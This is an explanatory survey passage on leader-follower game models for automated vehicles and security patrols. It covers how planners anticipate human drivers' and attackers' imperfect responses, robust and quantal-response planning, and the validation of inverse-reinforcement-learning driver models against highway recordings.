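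Stefansson and colleagues applied the same two-layer method to a convoy of four automated trucks driving nine metres apart. A person used a keyboard to steer a simulated car past the trucks until a countdown warned of an oncoming vehicle, and then had to squeeze in between two of them. The two-layer controller predicted the merge and opened a gap early. A controller with only the half-second horizon started to brake when the car was already moving over, and in one run it almost hit the car. Both controllers were tested on the same recording of the person's driving, so the comparison shows how well each anticipated a person, but not how people would respond to it. Stefansson and colleagues also had to penalise the truck heavily for a crash between the car and the oncoming vehicle. Without this penalty, the truck might close the gap to keep the car out.

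### Predictors that learn from completed merges

A planner can also use a predictor trained on recorded traffic as its response model. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes the query to such a predictor as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The predictor takes one road user's future path as an input and estimates how another will move. This lets a planner compare its options without assuming anything about the other driver's payoffs or rationality.

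A predictor trained on recorded driving can overestimate how often drivers will make room for a car that merges regardless of what they do. Suppose the recordings contain 100 attempts to merge. In 60 of them, the driver behind braked to make room and the merge went ahead. In the other 40, the driver behind kept speed and the merging driver gave up. Because the driver behind braked in every completed merge, an accurate predictor given a completed merge as the car's future path will predict braking with certainty. But if the car goes ahead regardless, drivers like these will make room only 60% of the time. In the merging game, the expected value of cutting in would then be −2.2, rather than the 3 implied by the prediction.

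The error arises because the completed path contains information about the other driver. People finish a merge partly because another driver has let them in, whereas the planner chooses the path itself. It therefore has to predict how the driver would behave if the car were made to follow that path, whatever the driver did. Tang and colleagues (2022) call this interventional behaviour prediction, as opposed to conditional prediction. The mistake closely resembles the one in an open-loop game, since in both cases the predicted driver responds now to something the car will do only later.

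Predicting step by step can reduce the problem, because the driver's predicted movement at each moment depends only on what both cars have done up to then. The end of the merge therefore can't influence the prediction of its beginning. But some hidden causes can remain. If the merging drivers in the recordings waited for a wave or a flash of headlights that the data do not include, their first move towards the lane is already evidence that somebody had agreed to let them in.

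### Working out who is leading

A driver who has seen the car may still intend to go first. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the car estimate each nearby driver's role. Its controller updates a belief about whether the driver is a leader, who will proceed, or a follower, who will yield. Sadigh's controller did the same for attentive and distracted drivers.

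Suppose that in the merging game a follower brakes nine times in ten when a car edges over, and a leader only one time in ten. The machine starts with even odds that the driver is a follower or a leader. If the driver brakes slightly, the probability that he is a follower rises to 90%, but the chance that he will keep speed at the next step is still 18%, counting both roles. This is above the 15% limit, so the machine should wait. If he brakes again, the chance falls to 11% and the machine can go. Each observation takes up time and road, and a short slip road may not have room for many.

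The follower in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) doesn't know the leader's path, so the model also demands less of him than Sadigh's does. He considers everything the leader might do and chooses the path whose worst outcome is best, so he yields out of caution. A leader assumes that the other player is such a follower. Since both drivers can be leaders or both can be followers, the model allows for collisions between two leaders and delays between two followers, which fixed roles rule out.

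Liu and colleagues give the merging car 162 possible paths, some of which abandon a lane change halfway. The controller picks the best path whose estimated probability of staying safe is high enough. It merged successfully 97.5% of the time in tests against recorded traffic from US Highway 101. The recorded cars followed their original paths whatever the merging car did, so this is a good test of whether the controller avoids forcing its way in front of drivers who will not react, but it doesn't measure how often real drivers would have made room.

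He and colleagues also try to change the driver's role. In their model, the driver watches the car, estimates whether it is leading or following, and may switch to the opposite role. A driver who had meant to go first at a junction may therefore give way if the car approaches confidently. The planner considers four possible futures, one for each combination of the driver's current role and the role after reconsidering. It must keep the estimated risk of coming too close within 2%.

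In the simulations, the two vehicles approached a junction at about 4 metres per second, from about 20 metres away. When the driver started as a leader, a car with fixed roles never reached it first in 1,000 runs. The persuasive planner's results depended on how willing it assumed the driver was to switch roles.

| Driver's actual chance of switching | Chance the car assumes | Car arrives first |
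|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 100% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 98% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% |

There were no collisions, even when the car greatly overestimated the driver's willingness to give way. But when the assumed chance of his giving way fell from 98% to 95%, the car stopped trying to persuade him. He and colleagues link this to the 2% limit on risk. A 5% chance that the driver will insist on going first exceeds that limit, so the car lets him go. Nobody could claim to know with 98% certainty that a real driver will give way, so a planner with a realistic estimate and this safety limit would hardly ever persuade anyone. The simulated driver also reasoned exactly as the planner's model assumes drivers do, apart from how likely he was to give way, and He and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

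### Seeing the move with a small error

Even a driver who is watching can misread what he sees. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, proved that in theory the slightest chance of this can wipe out a leader's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
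|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower always wants to match the leader. The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, so if they move simultaneously, both play C and she gets 4. If he sees her move before choosing his own, she plays S, he matches it, and she gets 5.

Now suppose that he sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If he is certain that she plays S, he will treat any sighting of C as an error and play S anyway. But then she can switch to C and collect 6, because he will still play S. So there is no equilibrium in which she definitely plays S. The only equilibrium in pure moves is for both to play C, as if he could see nothing. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, state the general result that if the follower has a single best reply to each move, the noisy game has the same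 pure equilibria as the simultaneous game, however small the noise.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. With 1% noise, Bagwell's example has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. Because she occasionally plays C, a sighting of C is as likely to be true as false, so the follower can't dismiss it. He plays S whenever he sees S. When he sees C, he plays S about 49% of the time and C otherwise, which is just enough of a threat to keep her playing S. Her average payoff is 4.99, and the outcome approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium as the noise disappears. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found a similar result for several leaders and followers. When the noise is small, there is almost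 always an equilibrium outcome close to at least one of the noise-free outcomes.

The merging game is less vulnerable than Bagwell's example. The machine's preferred outcome, in which it cuts in and the human brakes, is already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so it survives the noise. But so does the other pure equilibrium, in which the machine waits and the human keeps speed. If the human could see the machine's move perfectly, the machine could rule out this second equilibrium by cutting in. With noise it can't, because a driver who is sure that such cars always wait may mistake a glimpse of one moving over for a wobble in its lane.

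Bagwell's argument does apply fully to moves that a planner makes only for their effect on the driver. In the earlier example of a car that intrudes into the next lane to slow the driver behind, the best intrusion was 0.625 of the car's width. If the driver's speed were already settled, the car would do better to return to its own lane. The same is true of any plan that the 2016 method finds by setting the total derivative to zero, if the influence term is not zero. The direct term must then also be nonzero to cancel it, so the car could gain by changing its plan while the driver's reply stayed the same. Such a plan is never part of a pure equilibrium when moves are simultaneous, and by Bagwell's reasoning a little noise also rules it out in the leader-follower game.

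Looking also takes effort, which for a driver can be a glance in the mirror. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that in many standard games, if observing the leader reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, both players get the same payoffs as if the follower could not see the leader's move. A follower who is sure what the leader will do gains nothing by checking, and once he stops checking, the leader has no reason to keep to her plan. The paper also shows that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, as in quantal response equilibrium.

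Laboratory results also favour the leader. Huck and Müller had economics students play a game of Bagwell's type for money over five rounds, with a new opponent each round. Each noise level had twenty leaders.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders who committed, round 1 | Leaders who committed, round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

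Nearly all the followers went along. Contrary to Bagwell's prediction, commitment became more common with experience in both noisy versions. Huck and Müller suspect that the leaders without noise got bored. These results ease the worry raised by the theorem, but they are less reassuring about a single encounter in traffic. When signals were wrong one time in ten, only about a third of the leaders tried to commit in the first round, and a driver at a slip road doesn't get four practice rounds with feedback. The followers also had to write their decisions on the same envelope that showed the signal, so they were almost certain to see it. Even experienced players may not settle on commitment, since Oechssler and Schlag, in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, found that all but one of the learning processes they analysed could also end with both players choosing C.

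### Moves that are easy to read

If people see a machine's intentions imperfectly, the machine may do better by choosing behaviour that is easier to read, even if another choice would be better against someone who saw its intentions perfectly. Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, where the leader chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities and the follower has to estimate those probabilities from earlier interactions. They use the term "inferability gap" for the payoff the leader loses because the follower is uncertain.

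In their example, a car with right of way approaches a pedestrian and stops with probability p. If the car stops, it gets 0, and the pedestrian gets 2 for waiting or 1 for stepping out early and risking a fine. If the car proceeds and the pedestrian waits, the car gets 2 and the pedestrian gets 0. If the car proceeds and the pedestrian crosses, the car gets −8 for an emergency stop and the pedestrian gets 1. Waiting is worth 2p to the pedestrian on average and crossing is worth 1, so a pedestrian who knows p waits whenever it is above one half. The car does best by stopping just over half the time, which gives it an average payoff of almost 1.

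A pedestrian who has met the car once knows only whether it stopped. About half the time it didn't, so this pedestrian crosses at the second meeting, and the car's average payoff there is about −1.5. A car that always stops gets 0, but the pedestrian understands it after one meeting. Karabag and colleagues proved that the gap is smaller when the leader's behaviour is less random. They also proved that it shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of meetings, so halving it can take four times as many meetings.

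A car's behavior can also seem random to a pedestrian when it isn't. Karabag and colleagues point out that a car might follow a strict rule based on its exact distance from the crossing, but a pedestrian who can't judge that distance would see it stop only some of the time. A planner that recomputes its path every tenth of a second could easily give the same impression.

They tested the idea with 24 people in a driving simulator. Each participant approached a T-junction and tried to turn left in front of an automated car, with virtual rewards that matched the pedestrian example. The six types of car had stopping probabilities from 10% to 90%. Each participant met two of the types, 15 times each, and estimated before every meeting how likely the car was to stop. Most first guesses were 50%. The estimates quickly approached the true figure for cars that stopped 10% or 90% of the time, and varied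 much more for those in between.

If drivers had known the odds and responded optimally, the car that stopped 60% of the time would have averaged 0.8, ahead of 0.5 for the 75% car and 0.2 for the 90% car. With real participants, the 60% car did worse than the other two. Its average was below zero, so even a car that always stopped would have done better. With about eight people per type, the exact ranking is uncertain, but the result agrees with the theory and with simulations by Karabag and colleagues.

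The cars that stopped less than half the time departed from the theory in the other direction, doing better than it predicted. In theory, a driver who knew the odds would proceed every time, forcing these cars into frequent emergency stops. The cars did better partly because participants misjudged the odds. They also did better than they would have if each participant had responded optimally to the stops seen so far, which Karabag and colleagues attribute to participants' general tendency to stop, even when going ahead would have earned them more.

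## People who do not choose the best response

A driver can see a car moving over, believe it will go ahead, and still choose the wrong response. The quantal response model allows for such mistakes. Under this model, waiting becomes the machine's better choice in the merging game once the driver's precision λ falls below about 0.13.

At λ = 0.3, the human has a 3.6% chance of keeping speed after a cut-in. On average, cutting in is then worth 2.54 to the machine, and waiting is worth 0.57. At λ = 0.1, the chance rises to 25%, and the average values fall to −0.25 for cutting in and 0.52 for waiting.

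A planner that assumes λ = 0.3 therefore cuts in every time and predicts a crash in about one in 28 cut-ins. No carmaker could accept that rate, but it is acceptable under these payoffs because the machine's payoff for a crash is only 13 points lower than for a successful merge. If the human's crash payoff stayed at −10, the machine would wait only if its own crash payoff were below about −65. The 2016 planner of Sadigh and colleagues ignores such errors, so it assigns these crashes zero probability.

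### Guards, doors and ties

The largest body of human experiments on leader-follower models comes from security games. A defender has too few guards to cover all her targets, so she places them at random, using probabilities she commits to in advance. An attacker can learn the probabilities by watching, but he doesn't know where the guards are today. He picks one target, and both sides' payoffs depend on whether it is guarded.

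Suppose one guard protects two doors. A thief gains 2 at door A or 1 at door B if the guard is at the other door, and nothing if he meets the guard. The defender loses 1 if he succeeds at A and 10 if he succeeds at B, so she would much rather he tried A. If the guard stands at A with probability p, the thief expects to gain 2(1 − p) at A and p at B. He has no reason to switch to B as long as p is at most 2/3. The defender's expected loss from an attempt on A is 1 − p, so she raises p to exactly 2/3 and expects to lose 1/3.

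At p = 2/3, however, both doors are worth the same to the thief. The defender loses 6.7 on average if he picks B and 3.5 if he tosses a coin. The logit formula gives two equally good replies the same probability at every λ, so she loses just as much to a thief who is almost perfectly precise as to one who chooses at random.

The usual defence of the tie-breaking convention is that the leader can move slightly away from the tie, so that the reply she wants becomes strictly better for the follower. This is enough against a thief who never makes a mistake. But *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a noisy thief, the difference in value has to be around 1/λ or more to change his behaviour much, and creating that difference can leave the defender much worse off elsewhere.

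Rahman and colleagues also proved a general version of the coin-toss result. As a quantal attacker becomes more precise, the defender's payoff from the exact best-response plan approaches her average over all the tied targets, whereas under the convention she would get the best of them. They calculated the gap for a simulated network of 16 devices with real software flaws, where the defender places decoys and the attacker picks a device. With one version of the standard severity scores for such flaws, five devices tied, and the defender got about half a point less than the −76.9 she expected. With an older version, nine devices tied, and she got about −80 instead of the −63.1 she expected.

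### Three pirates and eight doors

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested patrols on people in a game modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and the subject picked one door and tried to steal the treasure behind it. The screen showed both sides' rewards and penalties for every door. Before choosing, subjects saw either zero, five or twenty guard placements, or the exact probability of a guard at each door. The 218 subjects played 2,960 games in total. In the main experiments, engineering students started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents for each point.

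One of the patrols came from DOBSS, the exact best-response solver that scheduled security at the airport. Another, called maximin, gave the defender the highest payoff she could guarantee whatever the thief did. Pita and colleagues compared these with their own method, COBRA, which assumes that the thief may pick any door whose payoff is within a set margin of his best one, and plans for whichever of these doors is worst for the defender. The margin was 2.5 points, which included three or four doors.

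COBRA also assumes that people's estimates of the guards' lottery lean towards equal odds, a bias that psychologists call anchoring:

x′ = α/n + (1 − α)x

Here x is the true probability of a guard placement, n is the number of possible placements, x′ is the probability the person acts on, and α is the strength of the bias. If the pirates choose between two placements with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and α is 0.5, the person acts as if the probabilities were 0.65 and 0.35.

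In the first of four payoff structures, when players saw the exact probabilities on screen, the DOBSS patrol averaged −2.19 points and the better version of COBRA averaged −0.33. The DOBSS patrol is optimal in theory, but it did worse than the maximin patrol, which makes no assumptions about the thief and guaranteed at least −1.63.

The defender's expected payoff under DOBSS was 0.39, assuming that subjects would choose one particular door. Between 7.5% and 20% of them chose it, depending on how much they had observed. Among those who knew the exact probabilities, 12.5% did, the same share as if they had picked one of the eight doors at random. The other subjects may not have been making serious mistakes, because the patrol made some other doors practically as good for them as the predicted one. When subjects chose one of these doors, the defender lost about 4.6 points on average.

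The experiment somewhat favoured robust methods, because Pita and colleagues designed three of the four payoff structures so that small departures from the best reply would hurt the defender. In the mildest of the three, the DOBSS patrol did significantly better than all the others when subjects knew the probabilities. A COBRA patrol with a different α later did slightly better there (−1.35 against −1.5), but the researchers tried it only after seeing the first result. The fourth structure was zero-sum, with one side's gain always the other's loss. A thief's mistake in such a game can only help the defender, so she gains nothing by preparing for near-best replies. The merge is different, because a driver who wrongly keeps speed harms both sides.

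The evidence for anchoring is mixed. When subjects had observed nothing, the best patrols in all four structures were based on the assumption that people treat every placement as equally likely. In the second structure, raising α from 0 to 1 increased the defender's average from −1.46 to 0.7. But the patrol that scored −0.33 used α = 0.37 against subjects who could see the exact probabilities, when α should have been 0 under the theory. Pita and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to reason about complicated patrols. That is plausible, but the result is better evidence for using a less finely tuned patrol than for their explanation.

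### Patrols that expect mistakes

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) tested patrols that use quantal response in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. They ran a similar game online with seven payoff structures and ten patrols for each, and at least 80 people played each of the 70 combinations. Players saw the probability of a guard at every gate but learned their results only at the end, so the data show how people choose without any experience of being caught.

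The researchers estimated λ at 0.55 from 80 other online players, and at 0.76 from Pita and colleagues' earlier data. They then searched for the patrol with the highest average payoff against an attacker who chooses according to the logit formula. The patrol based on λ = 0.55 did significantly better than maximin in all seven payoff structures, better than the exact best-response patrol in six, and better than COBRA in five. The remaining differences were not significant.

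The logit formula was no better than exact best response at predicting which gate a player would choose, because both models treat the best reply as the most likely one. With either model, about two thirds of players chose a gate other than the most likely one. The logit formula was better at predicting how the other choices were spread. On a measure of the distance between predicted and actual shares, where 0 is a perfect match, exact best response scored 0.76 and the logit formula 0.22.

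COBRA's fixed margin failed when people made larger mistakes than it allowed for. At one gate, players gained 1 point if there was no guard and lost 10 if there was. Choosing this gate was too poor a move to fall within COBRA's margin, so COBRA guarded it at most 5% of the time. About 10% of players chose it, and the defender lost 6 points for each successful theft there.

Players also systematically favored the gate with the lowest chance of a guard more than its expected value justified. Yang and colleagues added a bonus for that gate to the logit formula, and the bonus that best fitted their data roughly doubled the odds of choosing it. They then tested two new payoff structures in which the patrol based on the ordinary logit formula left a valuable gate least protected. More than 10% of players chose that gate. The patrol based on the revised formula guarded it more, no players chose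 it, and the defender's average payoff was significantly higher.

Nguyen and colleagues took this idea further with a model called subjective utility quantal response. It keeps the logit formula but replaces the expected value of a target with a weighted sum:

S = w₁x + w₂R + w₃P

Here x is the probability of a guard, R is the attacker's reward for success and P is his penalty if caught. The weighted sum counts the chance of a guard separately from the reward and penalty, so the model can describe someone who avoids a well-guarded target even when the penalty is trivial. In an expected value, that chance matters only in proportion to what the attacker stands to gain or lose. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) notes that the weights describe the population as a whole, because there is too little data on any one person. A self-driving car also has too little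 data on each driver it meets, because it sees them for only a few seconds.

### When most people choose the worse option

With two options, the logit formula never gives the worse one more than a 50% chance. It can describe a person who often makes mistakes, but no value of λ fits a group in which most people make the same mistake. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) reports groups like this in choices involving risk.

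In one online study, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Stopping meant a fine for being late, while running a red light meant a $500 ticket. The chance that the light would turn red was either 5% or 95%. The researchers also varied whether people had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide, and how much they knew about the odds. Most people chose to stop in every condition. At 5%, this was the worse choice on average, because the expected cost of the ticket was only $25, less than the late fine. Participants picked the better option 93% of the time in other questions where the options differed greatly in value, so carelessness alone does not explain their choices.

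Kwon and colleagues explain this with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. It changes the payoffs before applying the logit formula, so that losses count for more than equal gains and small probabilities count for more than they should. The standard weighting formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.64, a value Yang and colleagues took from earlier experiments, a 5% chance counts as about 12%, so the expected cost of the ticket feels like $62.

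This model matched people's choices much better than the plain logit formula when the chance of a red light was 5%, and about equally well when it was 95%. The better match is weak evidence for prospect theory in particular, because the model has several more parameters and, with two options, only has to reproduce one percentage. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that it could overfit when data are scarce. The finding that most people stopped is more solid, and the plain formula cannot produce that result at any λ.

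In the security games, the patrols that Yang and colleagues based on prospect theory were usually worse than those based on quantal response. But their version of prospect theory assumed that the attacker always picks the target with the highest subjective value, or one close to it, while Kwon and colleagues allowed for random errors in people's choices. The two results are compatible if people both misjudge risks in a consistent direction and make random errors.

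Kwon and colleagues then tested whether the model helps a robot arm that stacks cups with a person. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. A robot that used the plain logit formula predicted that people would build the unstable tower, but in three quarters of the laboratory trials they built the stable one. As a result, the robot reached for cups they wanted and had to change course.

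Ten people worked with both robots. They finished faster with the one that predicted caution, and its arm travelled a shorter distance, though the difference in distance would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. Calling these people suboptimal is hard to justify, since they gave up one of 21 expected points to avoid an 80% chance of failure. A robot that always predicted the stable tower would also have been right most of the time.

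In the merging game, a driver's attitude to risk matters when he is unsure whether the machine will back off. If he counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, a typical estimate in this literature, the confidence he needs before keeping speed rises from 85% to 92%. It would rise further if he also gave extra weight to small chances of a crash. Loss aversion makes a driver who has noticed the car more likely to yield, so a planner that ignores loss aversion will sometimes wait when it could have gone. The dangerous error is to assume that a driver who likes to take risks will be cautious. Kwon and colleagues' model could represent drivers who speed up for a light that will probably turn red, but those drivers were simulated.

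### Guarding against near-best replies

Planners can deal with imperfect replies either by modelling people's errors or by preparing for the worst reply within some limit. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, analysed the worst-case approach in general form. Their leader considers every reply that costs the follower less than δ compared with his best one, and assumes that he picks the one worst for her:

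Choose m to maximise the lowest U(m, r) among all replies r with V(m, r) > V(m, R(m)) − δ.

The leader can use a robust plan without a theory of why the follower errs. The follower may have misread the leader's plan or miscalculated, or the leader may be slightly wrong about what the follower wants. The table compares the robust plan with the alternatives in the two-door game. It gives the defender's average payoff, with δ = 0.5 for the robust plan and λ = 3 for both the quantal plan and the noisy thief. In the first column of payoffs, the thief breaks ties in the defender's favour.

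| Plan | Guard at A | Thief picks his best door | Noisy thief | Thief always picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | 67% | −0.33 | −3.50 | −6.67 |
| Robust | 50% | −0.50 | −1.32 | −5.00 |
| Quantal response | 29% | −0.71 | −0.78 | −2.90 |
| Maximin | 9% | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

The robust plan gives up only 0.17 against a perfect thief and removes most of the loss from a noisy one. It still does worse than the quantal plan against the noisy thief, because he picks B 18% of the time even though B is half a point worse for him. The robust plan does not account for that possibility, just as COBRA did not account for the unattractive gate.

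Gan and colleagues proved a limit on how much payoff the leader can lose by planning robustly. The limit depends on the inducibility gap Δ, the largest margin by which the leader can make the follower prefer any given reply to all others. If the leader's payoffs run from 0 to 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the robust plan's payoff is at most δ/Δ below the payoff expected from the exact plan. The proof blends the exact plan with a second plan that makes the desired reply better for the follower by Δ. Giving the second plan a weight of δ/Δ makes every other reply at least δ worse for the follower, which rules it out. In the two-door game Δ is 1, so the theorem allows a loss of half the defender's payoff range, or 5 points, but the actual loss is only 0.17.

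Robust plans are also harder to compute. A plan that assumes an exact best response is easy to compute for a single known follower, but Gan and colleagues proved that finding a robust plan is NP-hard, even approximately. The running time of their exact method can double with each additional reply available to the follower. This is manageable when a driver can only brake or keep speed, but it would be a problem for a planner that considers many possible paths.

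Bulinski and colleagues recommend caution with the unstable lotteries they found to be typical. The leader can get almost the full payoff by stopping just short of the tie, but if she stops too close to it, a follower who gives up a little of his own payoff can still greatly reduce hers.

With several followers, the leader can face uncertainty even if nobody makes a mistake. For example, three drivers who respond to a merging car also respond to one another, and there may be more than one equilibrium among their responses. The standard theory lets the leader assume that the followers will reach the equilibrium she likes best. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) argues that she often has no reason to expect this, since another equilibrium may be better for all the followers. It has her plan for the equilibrium that is worst for her instead.

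Robust planning doesn't help much with the merge. Keeping speed after the machine cuts in gives the human 11 points less than the best response, so for any δ up to 11 a robust planner treats the crash as impossible and cuts in. Above 11 it treats the crash as certain and waits. The method protects a leader from nearly indifferent followers, who are the main weakness of a finely tuned patrol, but a driver who causes a crash has usually made a much bigger mistake.

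### Putting a number on the errors

A quantal response model allows for big mistakes, but the planner has to choose λ. Rahman and colleagues tested how much a wrong choice matters in their network games. They computed plans for six values of λ from 0.5 to 50 and ran each plan against simulated attackers with each of those values. The quantal plan, which they describe as a form of insurance, beat the exact best-response plan in all 144 comparisons across four games.

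The benefit was small in the game Rahman and colleagues studied most closely, at 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. They also report gains of 46% to 175% across 25 variations of the game, which is hard to reconcile with a difference of less than 1%. In another test, they kept the plan for λ = 2 but changed the rule the attacker used to choose a target. The quantal plan won against 12 of 18 attackers, roughly tied with two and lost narrowly to four, including attackers who usually gave the exact best response and otherwise picked a target at random. Rahman and colleagues also mention a later robust method, MATCH, which can beat quantal response when the model's parameters are badly set.

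A partly rational attacker can do more harm than either a perfect attacker or a nearly random one. In a network of eight devices, the defender's best achievable payoff was −48.9 against a perfect attacker, −47.3 against a nearly random one (λ = 0.1), and −51.2 against one in between (λ = 0.5). The defender does better at the two extremes because a nearly random attacker wastes most of his attempts and a perfect one is easy to steer.

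A planner could also estimate λ or the person's objective as it goes along. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), for instance, the leader chooses moves that reveal more about a simulated follower's costs.

A rough value of λ may be good enough for a patrol, where most of the benefit comes from not relying on ties. In the merge, the result depends on how often people make one rare and very harmful mistake, and the logit formula's estimate of that rate is extremely sensitive to λ. The human fails to brake in about one cut-in out of 425 with λ = 0.55, and about one in 4,270 with λ = 0.76. Yang and colleagues estimated both values from people playing much the same treasure game, and the patrols based on them performed about equally well.

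Neither value of λ carries over directly to driving. Each depends on the units of the payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. The players also had plenty of time, saw the odds on a screen and risked only a few cents, whereas a driver at a slip road has a second or two and no display of the odds.

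## Wrong models of what people want and do

A leader-follower planner also needs the driver's payoff, V. Engineers have to infer V from people's behavior, which depends on how well people choose as well as on what they want.

### An odd objective or a poor choice

Suppose that when the machine cuts in, a driver keeps speed one time in ten. The logit formula depends only on λ multiplied by the difference in value between the two replies, so two very different drivers fit this record equally well:

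| Driver | Advantage of braking | λ | Keeps speed | Keeps speed if braking becomes 1 point easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective, careless choice | 11 | 0.2 | 10% | 8% |
| Odd objective, careful choice | 1.1 | 2 | 10% | 1.5% |

The careless driver badly wants to avoid a crash but sometimes makes mistakes. The careful one finds hard braking almost as bad as a crash, perhaps because his bus is full of standing passengers. The machine can't tell them apart by watching more merges of the same kind, but it should treat them differently. Leaving a larger gap, so that gentle braking is enough, removes most of the risk with the careful driver and very little with the careless one.

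Inverse reinforcement learning usually resolves this ambiguity by assumption. The 2016 planner, for example, absorbs λ into the weights of the driver's reward. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) notes that several reward functions can explain the same driving. It uses a maximum-entropy method, which assumes as little as possible about the driver's choices beyond what the recorded features require. This gives the engineer a single reward function, but it may not be the driver's real objective.

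### A driver model meets recorded traffic

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested how well an inferred objective reproduces real driving. They rebuilt the driver model from the 2018 version of Sadigh and colleagues' planner, which came with enough mathematics and code to reproduce the model. As far as they knew, nobody had checked this kind of model against natural driving for use in such a planner. Researchers had tested the planners on simulated drivers, or on people in simple top-down simulators, where nobody feels the car move or fears a crash.

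The recordings came from highD, a dataset of drone footage of German motorways. Each recording covers about 400 metres of road, and a vehicle stays in view for 14 seconds on average. Siebinga and colleagues extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model has no term for that rule.

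For each lane change, they learned a separate set of weights on four features: speed, position in the lane, closeness to the edge of the road and closeness to other cars. They then tested the model under best-case conditions, putting the model driver back at the start of the same scene with that scene's weights and perfect knowledge of where the neighbouring cars would go.

The test's tactical stage checked which manoeuvre the model driver carried out, and its operational stage checked whether the driver's timing and safety margins were like a person's. Measuring only the distance from the recorded path could miss a serious error, because a car that drifts into the one beside it may be only slightly out of position.

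| What the model driver did | Share of 3,279 cases |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the person had | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

The model driver tailgated when it stayed in its lane, and when it did change lanes, it left less time before a potential collision than people did. The average inverse time to collision as the car crossed the line was 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for people, which corresponds to roughly two seconds and five seconds.

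The table leaves out the other 2,302 lane changes, for which the learning procedure found no usable weights. In nearly all of them, the search seems to have been moving towards weights that rewarded the driver for departing from his desired speed. If these cases count as failures, the model reproduced only 24% of the lane changes.

Many of the collisions began with a wrong estimate of the driver's objective. The model's collision feature depends only on distance, and a driver who changes lanes often has to move close to a car in the next lane. The learning procedure can fit this behaviour only by giving collisions a low weight. The modelled driver then stays in its lane, because moving over would still reduce its reward, and runs into the vehicle ahead, because the penalty for a crash is so small. In other cases the manoeuvre's benefit came too far in the future for the model to account for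 it, as when a driver joined a slow left lane to pass a lorry further on.

Siebinga and colleagues conclude that engineers should test a driver model on natural driving before building it into a controller. They expect more data to help only slightly, because the problem is in the features. They suggest replacing distance with a feature based on time to collision.

The 40% figure comes only from lane changes, so it doesn't measure the planner's overall accuracy or how well the model predicts drivers who stay in lane, which is much more common. The model also looked only a fifth of a second ahead, less than half the horizon of the 2016 planner, and learned each set of weights from a single manoeuvre. The test left out the leader-follower part, since the other cars kept to their recorded paths and no planner was trying to influence anyone. Siebinga and colleagues did not connect the model to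 a controller, so they could not determine which errors would matter on the road. For example, a car may just be too cautious if its model predicts that nearby drivers will accept tiny gaps, but it may accelerate into danger if the model wrongly predicts that a driver will stay in lane.

Huang and colleagues had more success with a different model and recordings from an American highway. Their model driver compares candidate paths, allows for the braking that each would force on other cars, and chooses by the logit formula. Weights learned for one driver fitted new situations almost as well as the training situations, and worked better than a single set of weights for everybody. These results suggest that inferring objectives from traffic may be feasible, but the main measure was closeness to the recorded path, which could hide the kind of error that the tactical test exposed.

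### Planners that set rules for groups

Some planners lead many people at once. If a tax planner fixes its rates and workers see them before deciding how much to work, the planner is a Stackelberg leader, and it is more firmly committed than a car in traffic. It still needs a model of how people will respond to rates they have never faced.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) models people's responses to tax using simulated workers who optimise. Four workers in a small virtual world gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Each learns by trial and error to maximise its own payoff, which rises with income after tax and falls with labour. The planner learns tax rates that maximise equality multiplied by productivity. The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. In simulation, the learned taxes scored 16% better than a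 leading formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The later journal version (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method recovers the theoretically optimal tax in a simple one-step economy.

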